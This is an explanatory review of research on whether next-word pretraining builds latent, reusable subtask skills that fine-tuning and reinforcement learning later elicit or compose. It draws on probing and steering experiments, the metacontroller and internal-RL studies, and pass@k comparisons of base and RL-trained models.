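# Latent skills in pretrained language models: does next-word prediction build reusable subtask structure before fine-tuning?

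## The claim, its rivals and what would count as evidence

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the network predicts each token in turn across a very large text collection that no human has labelled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the process with a nursery rhyme. Given "Mary", the network predicts the next word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the network's parameters to make "had" more probable. It then repeats the process with "Mary had".

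Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, mostly by checking the final result. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

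RL can greatly change a model's scores. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter base model and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from it with RL, on the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. The base model scored 10.8% and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 91.4%. RL may have taught the model most of that mathematics, or it may have brought out what was mostly already in the base model.

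The latent-skills claim is that next-word prediction already builds both the single steps of a solution (primitive skills) and the strategies for ordering them. On this view, post-training selects and assembles these into goal-directed behaviour. An ability that a model has but seldom shows is called a latent capability. Whether an ability is latent or missing matters in practice because anyone with the model's weights may be able to bring out a latent one with little effort, while a missing one needs new data and possibly a long, expensive round of training.

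### Four links that can fail separately

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, so researchers who look for intermediate results tend to look there. With that in hand, the claim comes apart into four statements:

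- *Representation*: pretraining forms internal states that stand for subtasks, for instance a pattern in the residual stream that tracks whether a running total is right.
- *Causal use*: these states drive what the model writes.
- *Reuse*: the same states serve in many different tasks.
- *Selection*: later training mainly picks out and joins skills that exist already.

Researchers can sometimes read a property from a model's activations even when its output doesn't depend on that property, so representation does not guarantee causal use. To establish causal use, they have to change the activations and see whether the text changes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an early case with evidence of both representation and causal use. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the text of 82 million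 Amazon product reviews without showing it any star ratings. A single neuron in the trained network indicated whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews, respectively.

Reuse is harder to establish. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes training a large model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long tasks that involved several tools but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, still went up. The authors compared runs from before and after training and saw better goal formation and more verification. Something carried over between domains, but the study does not isolate the cause, and a gain that appears during post-training cannot by itself show that pretraining built what carried over.

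The selection claim could be false even if everything else on the list is true, because pretraining might build plenty of reusable structure and RL might still add to it. Many papers on this point don't address each other's evidence. Some present evidence about internal states, and others about training gains.

### A model that begins to check its sums

Suppose a base model adds a column of figures and answers without checking the total. After RL, it adds the column again before answering and corrects itself if the two totals differ. There are four accounts of this change, and they make different predictions about the base model.

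On the elicitation account, the base model could already check sums but rarely did. A large enough sample of its answers should include some genuine checks, and a better prompt or very little training should make them common. The model checks more often after RL, but it should not catch kinds of error that the base model never catches.

According to the composition account, RL teaches the model to combine skills it already has. The base model can add, tell whether two numbers match and redo a sum on request, but it does not string these steps together unprompted. Tests of the separate steps should therefore succeed, while the full routine should be almost absent from the base model's samples and appear after RL, including on problems that the base model failed however often it was sampled. However, RL can reward only what the model produces. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three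 small models on two operations on strings of digits until they performed each almost perfectly. Before RL, none of them solved any held-out problem that mixed the two, and two of the three still solved none afterwards. The third improved a great deal because, according to its logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. The difference between eliciting a routine and composing one may therefore depend on a few lucky samples.

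The acquisition account holds that the base model lacks a necessary part of the skill. If so, it cannot tell that a total is wrong even when asked about it, and neither prompting nor heavy sampling helps. Rewarding correct answers should then achieve little until the training data includes sums that go wrong and get corrected. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in the same series that produced this condition. A model pretrained only on error-free solutions had not learned to correct errors. Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters did not teach it to, and fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it ran for about as long as pretraining. The experiment shows that a model can lack this part of the skill, but commercial base models may not, because ordinary web text contains many corrections.

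On the remaining account, the base model holds only surface statistics about which words tend to follow which. It has no skill of checking for RL to elicit or combine, and RL has instead made phrases like "let me check" more frequent. If this is right, the phrase should appear about as often after correct sums as after wrong ones, and performance should collapse when the format becomes unfamiliar.

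Kou and colleagues devised a test that bears directly on this. They take the opening steps of a correct solution, make a copy with one arithmetic error in it, and let the model continue both. Then they count how often a word of revision ("wait", "hmm", "actually") appears within two sentences. The hit rate *HR* is the frequency after an error, the false-alarm rate *FA* the frequency when there is none, and the measure of sensitivity is

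$$d' = z(HR) - z(FA),$$

where *z* converts a rate into units of the standard normal distribution. A *d′* of zero would mean that the words carry no information about errors. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, RL made the words a more sensitive alarm and also one that went off more readily. A pure change of phrasing would not have raised the sensitivity.

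Real training runs have produced something like the imaginary model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL directly on a base model and reported an "aha moment" at which the model began to reconsider what it had written. *SRPO* (2025) found little checking early in its RL run and much more later, and concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify itself. *Logic-RL* (2025) found some reflection by the tenth training step, then a slow rise in words such as "check" and "verify" over 1,800 steps, with no sudden jump.

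A rising curve of this kind is consistent with both elicitation and learning, so telling them apart requires testing the base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found self-validation in some base models, and RL did not always strengthen it.

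For the word "wait", by contrast, acquisition from data is by far the best explanation. Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs that started from base models which practically never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed nearly absent, and the other reflection phrases on their list did not replace it. Developers had instead fine-tuned another 14 models on written-out reasoning, also starting from bases without the word, and 13 of these picked it up. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from at most 0.04 uses per thousand tokens after the main pretraining stage to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. However, the absence of the word doesn't show that the behaviour is absent, because a model can redo a sum without announcing it.

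The term "base model" can also be misleading. OLMo-3's developers use it for a model they released after mid-training, and some other released base models have reasoning data in their pretraining mixtures too. If a base model can already do a task, the reason may be that its developers put worked examples of that task into the last part of pretraining.

Qu argues that whether RL creates new capabilities has no general answer until one specifies the state of the base model on the task. That seems right, and it means that elicitation, composition and acquisition need not compete as theories of post-training as a whole. One model could have a latent ability to check addition, unconnected skills for algebra, and nothing useful for geometry.

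### Parrots, simulated authors and superficial alignment

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of the surface-statistics account and dates from when debate centered on GPT-3. It described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Part of the argument is theoretical. A language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only forms, so the model has no access to meaning. Human readers supply the coherence themselves because they are used to inferring what a speaker intends. The argument also rests on studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and showed that the models' apparent understanding came from those cues.

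Andreas granted that a model trained on the writings of people who disagree has no coherent beliefs of its own, but argued that it can still infer the beliefs and goals of the likely author from the text so far, and that these inferred states shape what it writes next. These are the representation and causal-use links, applied to authors. As an illustration, Andreas generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed everything, including contradictions. No article named its author's type, but a small network trained on the articles encoded it. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) recovered the type with 98% accuracy after five tokens. Starting the network from the average state for one type made it write that type's propositions 89% of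 the time. Andreas described the evidence from real models as narrow slices, useful for specific tasks.

The standard wording of the selection link comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training, only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen prompts and answers, with no RL. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. This is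 good evidence that a few examples can teach a model the manner of an assistant. But human preferences on tasks like trip planning and parenting advice are much weaker evidence of whether a model can find an error in a calculation.

By 2026 the hypothesis has supporters and critics who do not always mean the same thing by it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and proposes a formal version of the hypothesis based on program length. Supporters cite adaptation that needs few examples or few parameters, or prompts that work without any training, while critics cite tasks on which performance keeps improving through extensive post-training. Much of the argument about RL is over whether a base model, given enough attempts, solves the same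 problems as its RL-trained version.

Emily Bender still describes language models as "stochastic parrots". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". In the debate that the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes, the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck answered the sceptical case by pointing to the models' progress from school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. Taken literally, Bender's remark is wrong, because a model could not get 91.4% of MATH-500 right by chance. The remark makes more sense if it means that next-word prediction does not aim at truth, but that describes RL badly, because the reward in RL depends on the right answer. A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, concludes that the criticism is refuted on some readings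 and sound on others because nobody defined it clearly. Another reply, *polly wants a better argument*, objects that an argument about systems trained only on linguistic form has not applied to any major model since 2023. This objection is stronger for today's products than for a text-only base model. The criticism that remains in 2026 is a specific and testable suspicion that a given model's success on a given task depends on cues in the wording.

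### Why a failed prompt does not show that an ability is absent

A base model continues documents, so a request is often a poor way to get the text one wants. In CSET's example, a base model given "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" goes on to write the function. If the prompt is a polite request for the same function, the model probably produces nothing useful.

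The effect can be large enough to distort a published comparison. Kou and colleagues measured the 10.8% before RL by running the base model with Open-Reasoner-Zero's own prompt template, and they note that the base model scores low with it. Some of the rise to 91.4% therefore reflects the template. Andreas cites a similar case from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, the model answered truthfully about 38% of the time. A prompt that presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith raised this to 58% without adding relevant facts, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

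Testing a skill on its own can still miss it. In Qu's experiment, the training data for some models included one of the two string operations only inside 300 longer worked examples. When tested on that operation alone, these models got it right at most 1% of the time. Yet they used it correctly within some complete solutions, and RL then raised their success rate on whole problems to between 17% and 40%. Sampling is also limited, because no finite number of failures can distinguish an answer with zero probability from a very rare one.

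A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill when the test rules out simpler explanations. *Physics of Language Models* gave base models three people's birth years, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the stated years gives 33.3% accuracy. Most models stayed within five points of that, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. The same models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly when the text stated the year outright and the prompt ended in the same words, so the format and the need to read the facts don't explain the failure. Changing the wording or the attribute did not help. However, the result covers only reasoning that the model does without writing out intermediate steps. The prompt left no room to write the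 intermediate person's name, which would have split the problem into two questions of the kind these models answer almost perfectly.

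## How predicting the next step can produce subgoals

Most text comes from people trying to achieve a goal that they often don't state. Someone writing to a bank for a refund may describe a payment, a broken promise and two unanswered calls before asking for money, and the goal shapes each of those sentences. A model will predict these sentences better if it infers the goal from the text so far. The same holds for records of behaviour, such as a robot's movements. This is the main theoretical reason to expect next-word prediction to build subgoals, the intermediate states that an agent must reach on the way to a goal.

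In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) treat pretraining as imitation from incomplete demonstrations. The learner sees what the demonstrators wrote or did, but not their goals, rewards or states of mind, which it has to infer to imitate the demonstrators well.

An agent is in a corridor with a red door at the left end and a blue door at the right, and is equally likely to be heading for either one. On each step it moves towards its own door with probability 0.9 and the other way with probability 0.1. A predictor is given the steps but not the goal, so before the first step, it can only assign each direction a probability of 50%. If the first step goes left, the odds on red become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, because an agent heading for the red door takes that step nine times as often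 as one heading for the blue door. After three steps to the left, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

If *b* is the belief in red, the best forecast for the next step is

$$P(\text{left}) = 0.9b + 0.1(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8b.$$

That comes to 50% at the start, 82% after one left step and 89.9% after three. A predictor that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit per step, while one that has inferred the goal gets close to 0.47 bits. Training that reduces prediction error therefore favours a network that infers the goal, even though nobody has labelled it.

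To predict an agent that pursues one goal after another, a model needs to track both the current goal and when it changes. Suppose the agent takes ten steps left, reaches the red door and sets off for the blue one. A predictor that treated the goal as permanent would by then assign odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of red, and the agent would have to take ten steps right before the odds returned to even. A better predictor treats arrival at a door as the likely end of one goal and starts its inference again.

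However, this argument describes the best possible predictor, and training may not find it. A transformer also does not have to keep the result in one place. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) discusses belief states, which are summaries of the past that predict the whole future as well as the full past does. Next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that a transformer forms them, because attention lets it look up any earlier token. In the corridor, it could count the steps again every time.

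The corridor is also an easy case because the formula ties the belief directly to the forecast. If two goals lie in the same direction, the next step is the same for both, so the training loss puts little immediate pressure on the model to distinguish them until the routes divide. Teoh and colleagues add a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. They prove that a model that meets both objectives perfectly must form belief states, and in their experiments the second objective improved planning and reasoning over ordinary next-token training. Whether ordinary pretraining also forms belief states is an empirical question.

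### Reading and steering subgoals in two small worlds

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google studied the question in two simulated worlds. In the first, an agent moves one cell at a time on a 7 × 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells. It has to visit certain colours in a set order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt. The second world has a similar layout with four colours on a 4 × 4 grid, but the agent is a four-legged robot called the ant. Each of the ant's actions sets the torque on eight joints, so walking to a colour takes many actions.

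A subgoal is a single colour in the ant's world and a fixed pair of colours in the grid world. With the colours numbered from 0 to 7, the four pairs are 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. The grid world's training tasks chain three of these pairs, while its test task chains six: 0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3. None of the five transitions between pairs in the test occurs in any training task. For example, 0-1 leads to 4-5 or 6-7 in training, but never to 2-3. The ant's training tasks chain three colours and its test task chains four, again using only transitions that don't occur in training.

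The training data recorded what expert agents saw and did, with no rewards, goals or task names. A program computed the grid-world routes, and the ant's demonstrations came from a separate agent trained by RL with extra hints about direction. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on these records, using a six-layer transformer for the grid world and an eight-layer recurrent model for the ant. The networks learned to predict the next action and the next observation, with an adjustable weight on predicting the observation. When that weight was very low, some grid-world models failed to form usable subgoal representations, though the researchers suspect this was a quirk of their environment.

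To look for subgoals, the researchers trained linear probes on the grid-world model's residual stream. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. The probes also gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent took more steps, just as belief grows in the corridor.

An accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret. No probe could be right all the time, because an agent's first steps towards a new subgoal are often ambiguous. But only two subgoals ever follow any given one in the training tasks, so a probe could beat chance even if the model tracked only the last subgoal completed. The intervention experiments are stronger evidence.

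For these, the researchers froze the base model and trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix *U* that changes the residual stream vector *e* at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

Because the change depends on *e*, the same controller can act differently in different situations, whereas a steering vector adds the same direction whatever the activations are. The researchers trained the controllers on a second set of demonstrations, in which each time step was labeled with the current subgoal, and then switched them on by hand in the order the test task required.

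The models completed the longer, reordered tasks at a high rate with their own weights unchanged. Of the four links, this is good evidence for causal use, and also for reuse within each world, since the same controller worked in new sequences and layouts. The controllers were trained, so they may have contributed some skill of their own. But each grid-world controller has only 8,192 adjustable numbers and applies a single linear map, which is unlikely to contain a method for finding routes around randomly placed walls. Most of that ability probably came from the base model.

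The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. The later layers probably turn a subgoal into individual actions, so a change close to the output comes too late. In tests on other models, the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

### A second network that finds the subgoals

So far the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels themselves. They next built a metacontroller, a second network that has to discover the subgoals from unlabelled demonstrations while the base model stays frozen. It works as follows at each time step *t*:

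1. An encoder reads the base model's activations and proposes a code, *z̃*, of eight numbers. It draws the code at random from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance it sets. During training, the encoder also receives a summary of the whole sequence, including the future.
2. A switching gate produces a value *β* between 0 and 1. It sees only the past.
3. The metacontroller moves the code already in use towards the proposal by the fraction *β*: $z_t = z_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot (\tilde{z}_t - z_{t-1})$, where ⊙ means multiplication number by number. If *β* is near 0, the old code stays. If it is near 1, the new one replaces it.
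4. A decoder turns the code into a controller matrix *U*, which changes the residual stream at mid-depth.
5. The remaining layers of the base model predict the next action from the changed activations.

The encoder needs the future during training because an agent's first steps rarely settle where it is going. An agent heading for a red cell may start exactly like one heading for a green cell. But an encoder that sees the future could also pass the next action straight through the code at every step, without finding any subgoals. To prevent this, the training loss includes a price on information:

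$$-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the action *a* from the observations *o* and the codes. The second is a penalty, weighted by the constant *α*, for how far the encoder's distribution departs from a standard Gaussian. The penalty also helps codes drawn at random from the standard Gaussian tend to produce meaningful behaviour later.

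The gate learned to stay almost closed for long stretches and to open when the demonstrator changed subgoal. The researchers call the resulting division of the sequences "essentially perfect", although they added no term that directly penalised switching. This result is striking because the ant's observations and actions are continuous and nothing in the data marks where one subgoal ends.

The codes themselves gave weaker results. The researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then injected them at step 30 of attempts on new layouts. The ant reached the intended colour in 36% of attempts, up from 23% without the injection. For a transition that never occurs in the training data, from colour 0 to colour 1, success rose from 10% to 24%. These gains show that a code keeps some of its meaning in a new layout, but injecting a randomly collected code is far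 from a reliable way to send the ant to a given colour.

### Reinforcement learning on codes instead of actions

RL on the test tasks is difficult because the agent receives a reward only if it completes the whole sequence. The researchers first applied an adapted version of GRPO, the RL algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, to the pretrained models, using the usual method of sampling one action at a time. The models initially succeeded in roughly one in a million attempts. They reproduced stretches of behaviour from the training data but did not try new combinations of subgoals, and RL failed. Qu's experiment with digit strings had the same problem.

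In what the researchers call internal RL, the search moves to the codes. A new policy, which has access only to past information, replaces the encoder and chooses a code. The decoder turns the code into a controller, and the base model takes ordinary actions one at a time under that controller until the gate signals a switch. The policy then chooses the next code. A reward at the end changes only the policy, while the base model, the decoder and the gate stay fixed.

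Choosing among subgoals instead of single moves makes the search much smaller. An attempt in the grid world can last 100 moves with four options each, but the test task is a sequence of only six subgoals, drawn from four possible ones. If every random code reliably led to one of the four, six codes in a row would be right once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. Real codes are noisier than that, so the figure is only illustrative.

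Internal RL also makes it easier to work out which decisions led to the reward. With ordinary RL, a success raises the probability of every action in the attempt, including the useless ones, and the noise from this grows with the number of steps. Internal RL has only a few choices to credit. The researchers support this with a simplified calculation of the variance of the training signal. The advantage depends on having compact codes that each govern a long stretch of behaviour.

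Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, while every alternative failed to learn within a million episodes. One alternative was CompILE, an earlier method for finding subroutines in unlabelled demonstrations. Another was a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every time step. This metacontroller began with a fairly high success rate, so changing activations at random was already a better way to explore than sampling actions. But it did not learn to succeed reliably, which suggests that holding a code for many time steps matters for learning as well as for exploration.

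Composition fits this result best of the accounts of RL in the previous section. The base model could already head for each subgoal but almost never joined them in the order the test required, and RL on codes taught a policy to do that. Pretraining seems to have built the behaviours, and perhaps the signals that mark their ends, but the gate that ends one subgoal and begins another came from training the metacontroller, which happened between pretraining and RL.

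### Frozen and jointly trained models

The metacontroller might have learned the subgoals from the demonstrations by itself and used the base model only to carry them out. To test what the pretrained model contributed, the researchers compared their setup, which froze the base model, with one that trained the base model and the metacontroller together on the same loss.

They ran both versions with a wide range of values for *α*, which sets how strongly training penalises information in the codes. For each run they plotted how much information the codes carried against how well the system predicted actions. With the frozen model, the curve had a gap where slightly more information greatly improved prediction. The runs on the better-predicting side of the gap were the ones whose gates opened when the subgoal changed. Because of this gap, training settled on subgoal-aligned switching for many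 values of *α*.

With joint training, the structure disappeared. For most values of *α*, the gate opened once at the beginning and then stayed closed. Internal RL on the jointly trained systems had a success rate close to zero.

The likely reason is that a base model whose weights can change may learn to produce a whole route from one code. The grid world has only 16 training tasks, so a single code at the start can identify the task, and more codes would add information without improving prediction much. A frozen model cannot learn to do this. If it already responds to a controller by heading for one subgoal, the metacontroller has to send another code when the next subgoal begins.

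Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds an internal representation that aligns well with the subgoals, and that freezing the model is essential for discovering them. The comparison supports this, though the ant world provides a cleaner test than the grid world. In the grid world, the jointly trained model started from random weights, so it lacked both pretraining and freezing, and either absence could explain the result. The ant's jointly trained model started from the pretrained weights, and allowing them to change was enough to lose the subgoals.

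The curves are also limited evidence because they come from one randomly chosen pretrained model in each world. The researchers used only one because the curves fall in different places for different models and would have blurred together if combined. They repeated the metacontroller's training ten times for each value of *α* and judged by eye whether the switching matched the subgoals. The RL results are broader, covering ten pretrained models with three metacontrollers for each.

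None of the comparisons used a frozen model that had been pretrained on aimless behaviour. If a metacontroller found the same subgoals in such a model, the metacontroller and its demonstrations would be mostly responsible for them. If it found none, there would be much stronger evidence that goal-directed pretraining had built the subgoals.

Freezing first does not always work better for learning abstract actions. *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025) compared joint training with a two-stage method in models that generate video. Each system extracted an action from one video and used it to generate another from a different starting image. In the examples shown, the jointly trained system preserved the intended movement, while the two-stage system often did not. Transferring a movement between videos does not require finding the subgoals of a long task, but the result does mean that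 a failure under joint training may reflect the particular loss and data as well as what pretraining contributed.

### From small worlds to language models

The experiment shows that next-step prediction can produce subgoals that are readable, steerable and useful for later RL. It provides much less evidence about how often this happens in language models. Every demonstration came from an agent pursuing a goal in a world that the researchers had built from a few reusable subgoals. They also designed the metacontroller to suit such tasks, for instance by treating each new code as independent of earlier ones. Andreas's toy encyclopedia has a similar limitation, because its hidden structure was also simple and put there by researchers.

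Ordinary text is messier. A forum thread has several authors, each of whom may have more than one aim, and some of its sentences serve no clear aim. Pretraining may cope with this, since the base models still formed usable subgoal representations when the researchers replaced some of the demonstrators' moves in the grid world with random ones. The metacontroller was more sensitive to this noise and found the subgoals better with cleaner demonstrations, so the researchers trained it on near-optimal behaviour. A language model might therefore contain subgoals that this method would miss. If researchers did find them by training the metacontroller on carefully written solutions, they would also have to show that those solutions had not supplied the structure.

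Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because their setup is controlled, and they propose trying internal RL next on reasoning in language models. Other researchers have found evidence that a language model plans when it writes rhyming poems, but they used different methods and had no RL stage of this kind.

Replication has barely begun. The PyPI page for *metacontroller-pytorch*, an independent open-source version, credits contributor Diego Calanzone with reproducing the interpretable division into segments in BabyAI, another grid world. It lists work on the original coloured-cell environment as ongoing and reports no replication of the RL results.

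No one appears to have published a replication in a language model, although several projects use parts of the same method. The most similar in how it divides the work is *MetaCtrl* (2026), which keeps a reasoning model frozen and trains a separate controller. After each stretch of reasoning, the controller chooses an action from a discrete set, which leads the frozen model to produce the next stretch. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how much computation the reasoning uses. Because the controller does not act on the model's activations, *MetaCtrl* does not test whether pretraining has already divided them into subgoals.

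Other projects also apply RL to continuous vectors, as internal RL does. According to *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), the CoLA system introduced learned latent actions into the RL fine-tuning of language models. The 2026 paper extends this approach to agents that handle both images and text. It learns the action space from image-text pairs and a much larger amount of text-only data.

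Work on latent reasoning, in which a model does some of its reasoning in vectors instead of words, suggests that the move to language will not be simple. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) found that applying GRPO directly to these vectors was unstable, partly because exploration strayed outside the range of vectors the model could use, and partly because training on several correct but different paths at once could do harm. With fixes for these problems, RL gave steady gains and much shorter reasoning than the ordinary version.

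*Beyond Imitation* (2026) deals with exploration by first learning a smooth space of codes, which is also one purpose of the information penalty in the metacontroller. However, it learns this space from written-out reasoning, so the examples may have supplied the steps that the codes represent. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) trains a language model to switch between text and latent reasoning, so its results are not evidence that pretraining produces such a switch. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* describes a split between planning and execution in language models, but the split emerges during RL.

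A direct test would be to train a metacontroller on a frozen, text-only base model and check whether the metacontroller's gate opens where one step of a solution ends and another begins. The metacontroller's codes would also have to work on unfamiliar problems and in new orders. As a control, researchers would need to repeat the procedure on a frozen model pretrained on text whose purposeful structure had been scrambled. If that model yielded the same steps, they would have come from the metacontroller's training, not pretraining.

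## Sample the base model and compare it with the trained one

The most direct test of the elicitation account is to give a base model the same problem many times and see whether any of its answers are correct.

Researchers compare a base model with the version that RL produced from it, using problems whose answers a program can check. Both models get the same prompts, sampling settings and token budget (the maximum length of an answer). An answer cut off by the budget normally counts as wrong, so a model that writes long answers can score lower than a more concise one that reasons no better.

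Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let each model write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens but still lets attempts differ. They left worked examples out of the prompts, although developers usually include them when evaluating base models. Using the same prompt for both models shows what training changed, but it may understate the base model's ability, as Open-Reasoner-Zero's template did.

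### Pass@k and lucky answers

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Sampling exactly *k* answers would give a noisy estimate, so researchers sample a larger number and calculate, for each problem,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here *n* is the number of answers sampled, *c* is the number that are correct, and *k* is the number of attempts allowed, which can't exceed *n*. The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick *k* of the *n* answers, and the top counts the picks in which every answer is wrong. If 10 answers are sampled, one is correct, and *k* is 5, then 126 of the 252 possible picks leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 50%.

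Pass@*k* rises quickly with *k*, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, the probability that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 on that problem is about 99%.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach a correct final answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one of these 1,000 numbers at random each time would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. If a model's flawed reasoning narrowed the candidates to 50, including the right one, a random guess among them would have a 2% chance of being correct on each attempt and a 99% chance of being correct at least once in 256 attempts.

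*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that, as k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any problem with a nonzero chance of success. It proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem only if at least a fraction τ of the sampled answers are correct. This removes most lucky guesses, but also the rare successes that a search for latent abilities is meant to find. Other researchers choose tasks that limit guessing. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice questions, and Yue and colleagues include programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

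### Base models that overtake their trained versions

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes and a Llama 3.1 base model with versions that another project had trained with RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at *k* = 128.

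The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured how both ends of the curve moved:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
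| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL training quadrupled accuracy on the training problems but slightly reduced the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts. The problems that the base and RL models solved also overlapped almost completely. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, a base model solved 23 and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Less varied answers seem to explain only part of why the RL model falls behind the base model at large *k*. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it did a little better but still fell behind. Pass@k also appears able to detect new abilities, since a model that developers had fine-tuned on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every *k*.

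Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains every reasoning path the RL model uses. Their results give good evidence that these RL runs added few newly solvable problems. The evidence that RL generally removes some is weaker, because with three of the six RL algorithms they compared, pass@256 on the test problems ended slightly above the base model's. Because a lead of one problem on a 30-problem contest is 3.3 percentage points, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) proposes paired statistical tests for whether the RL model is both better at some small *k* and worse at some larger one.

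Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18. The base model got seven of these right, each in fewer than 5% of attempts. One of the seven was ambiguous, and five of the other six had a sound solution.

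Reading solutions by hand can also miss errors. One AIME problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to it as correct, and the formula and the answer of 73 are right. But the solution adds up the four ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. The model, which had no RL, also checks its work in this solution. Its first attempt gives a negative number of residents, which it rejects before trying again.

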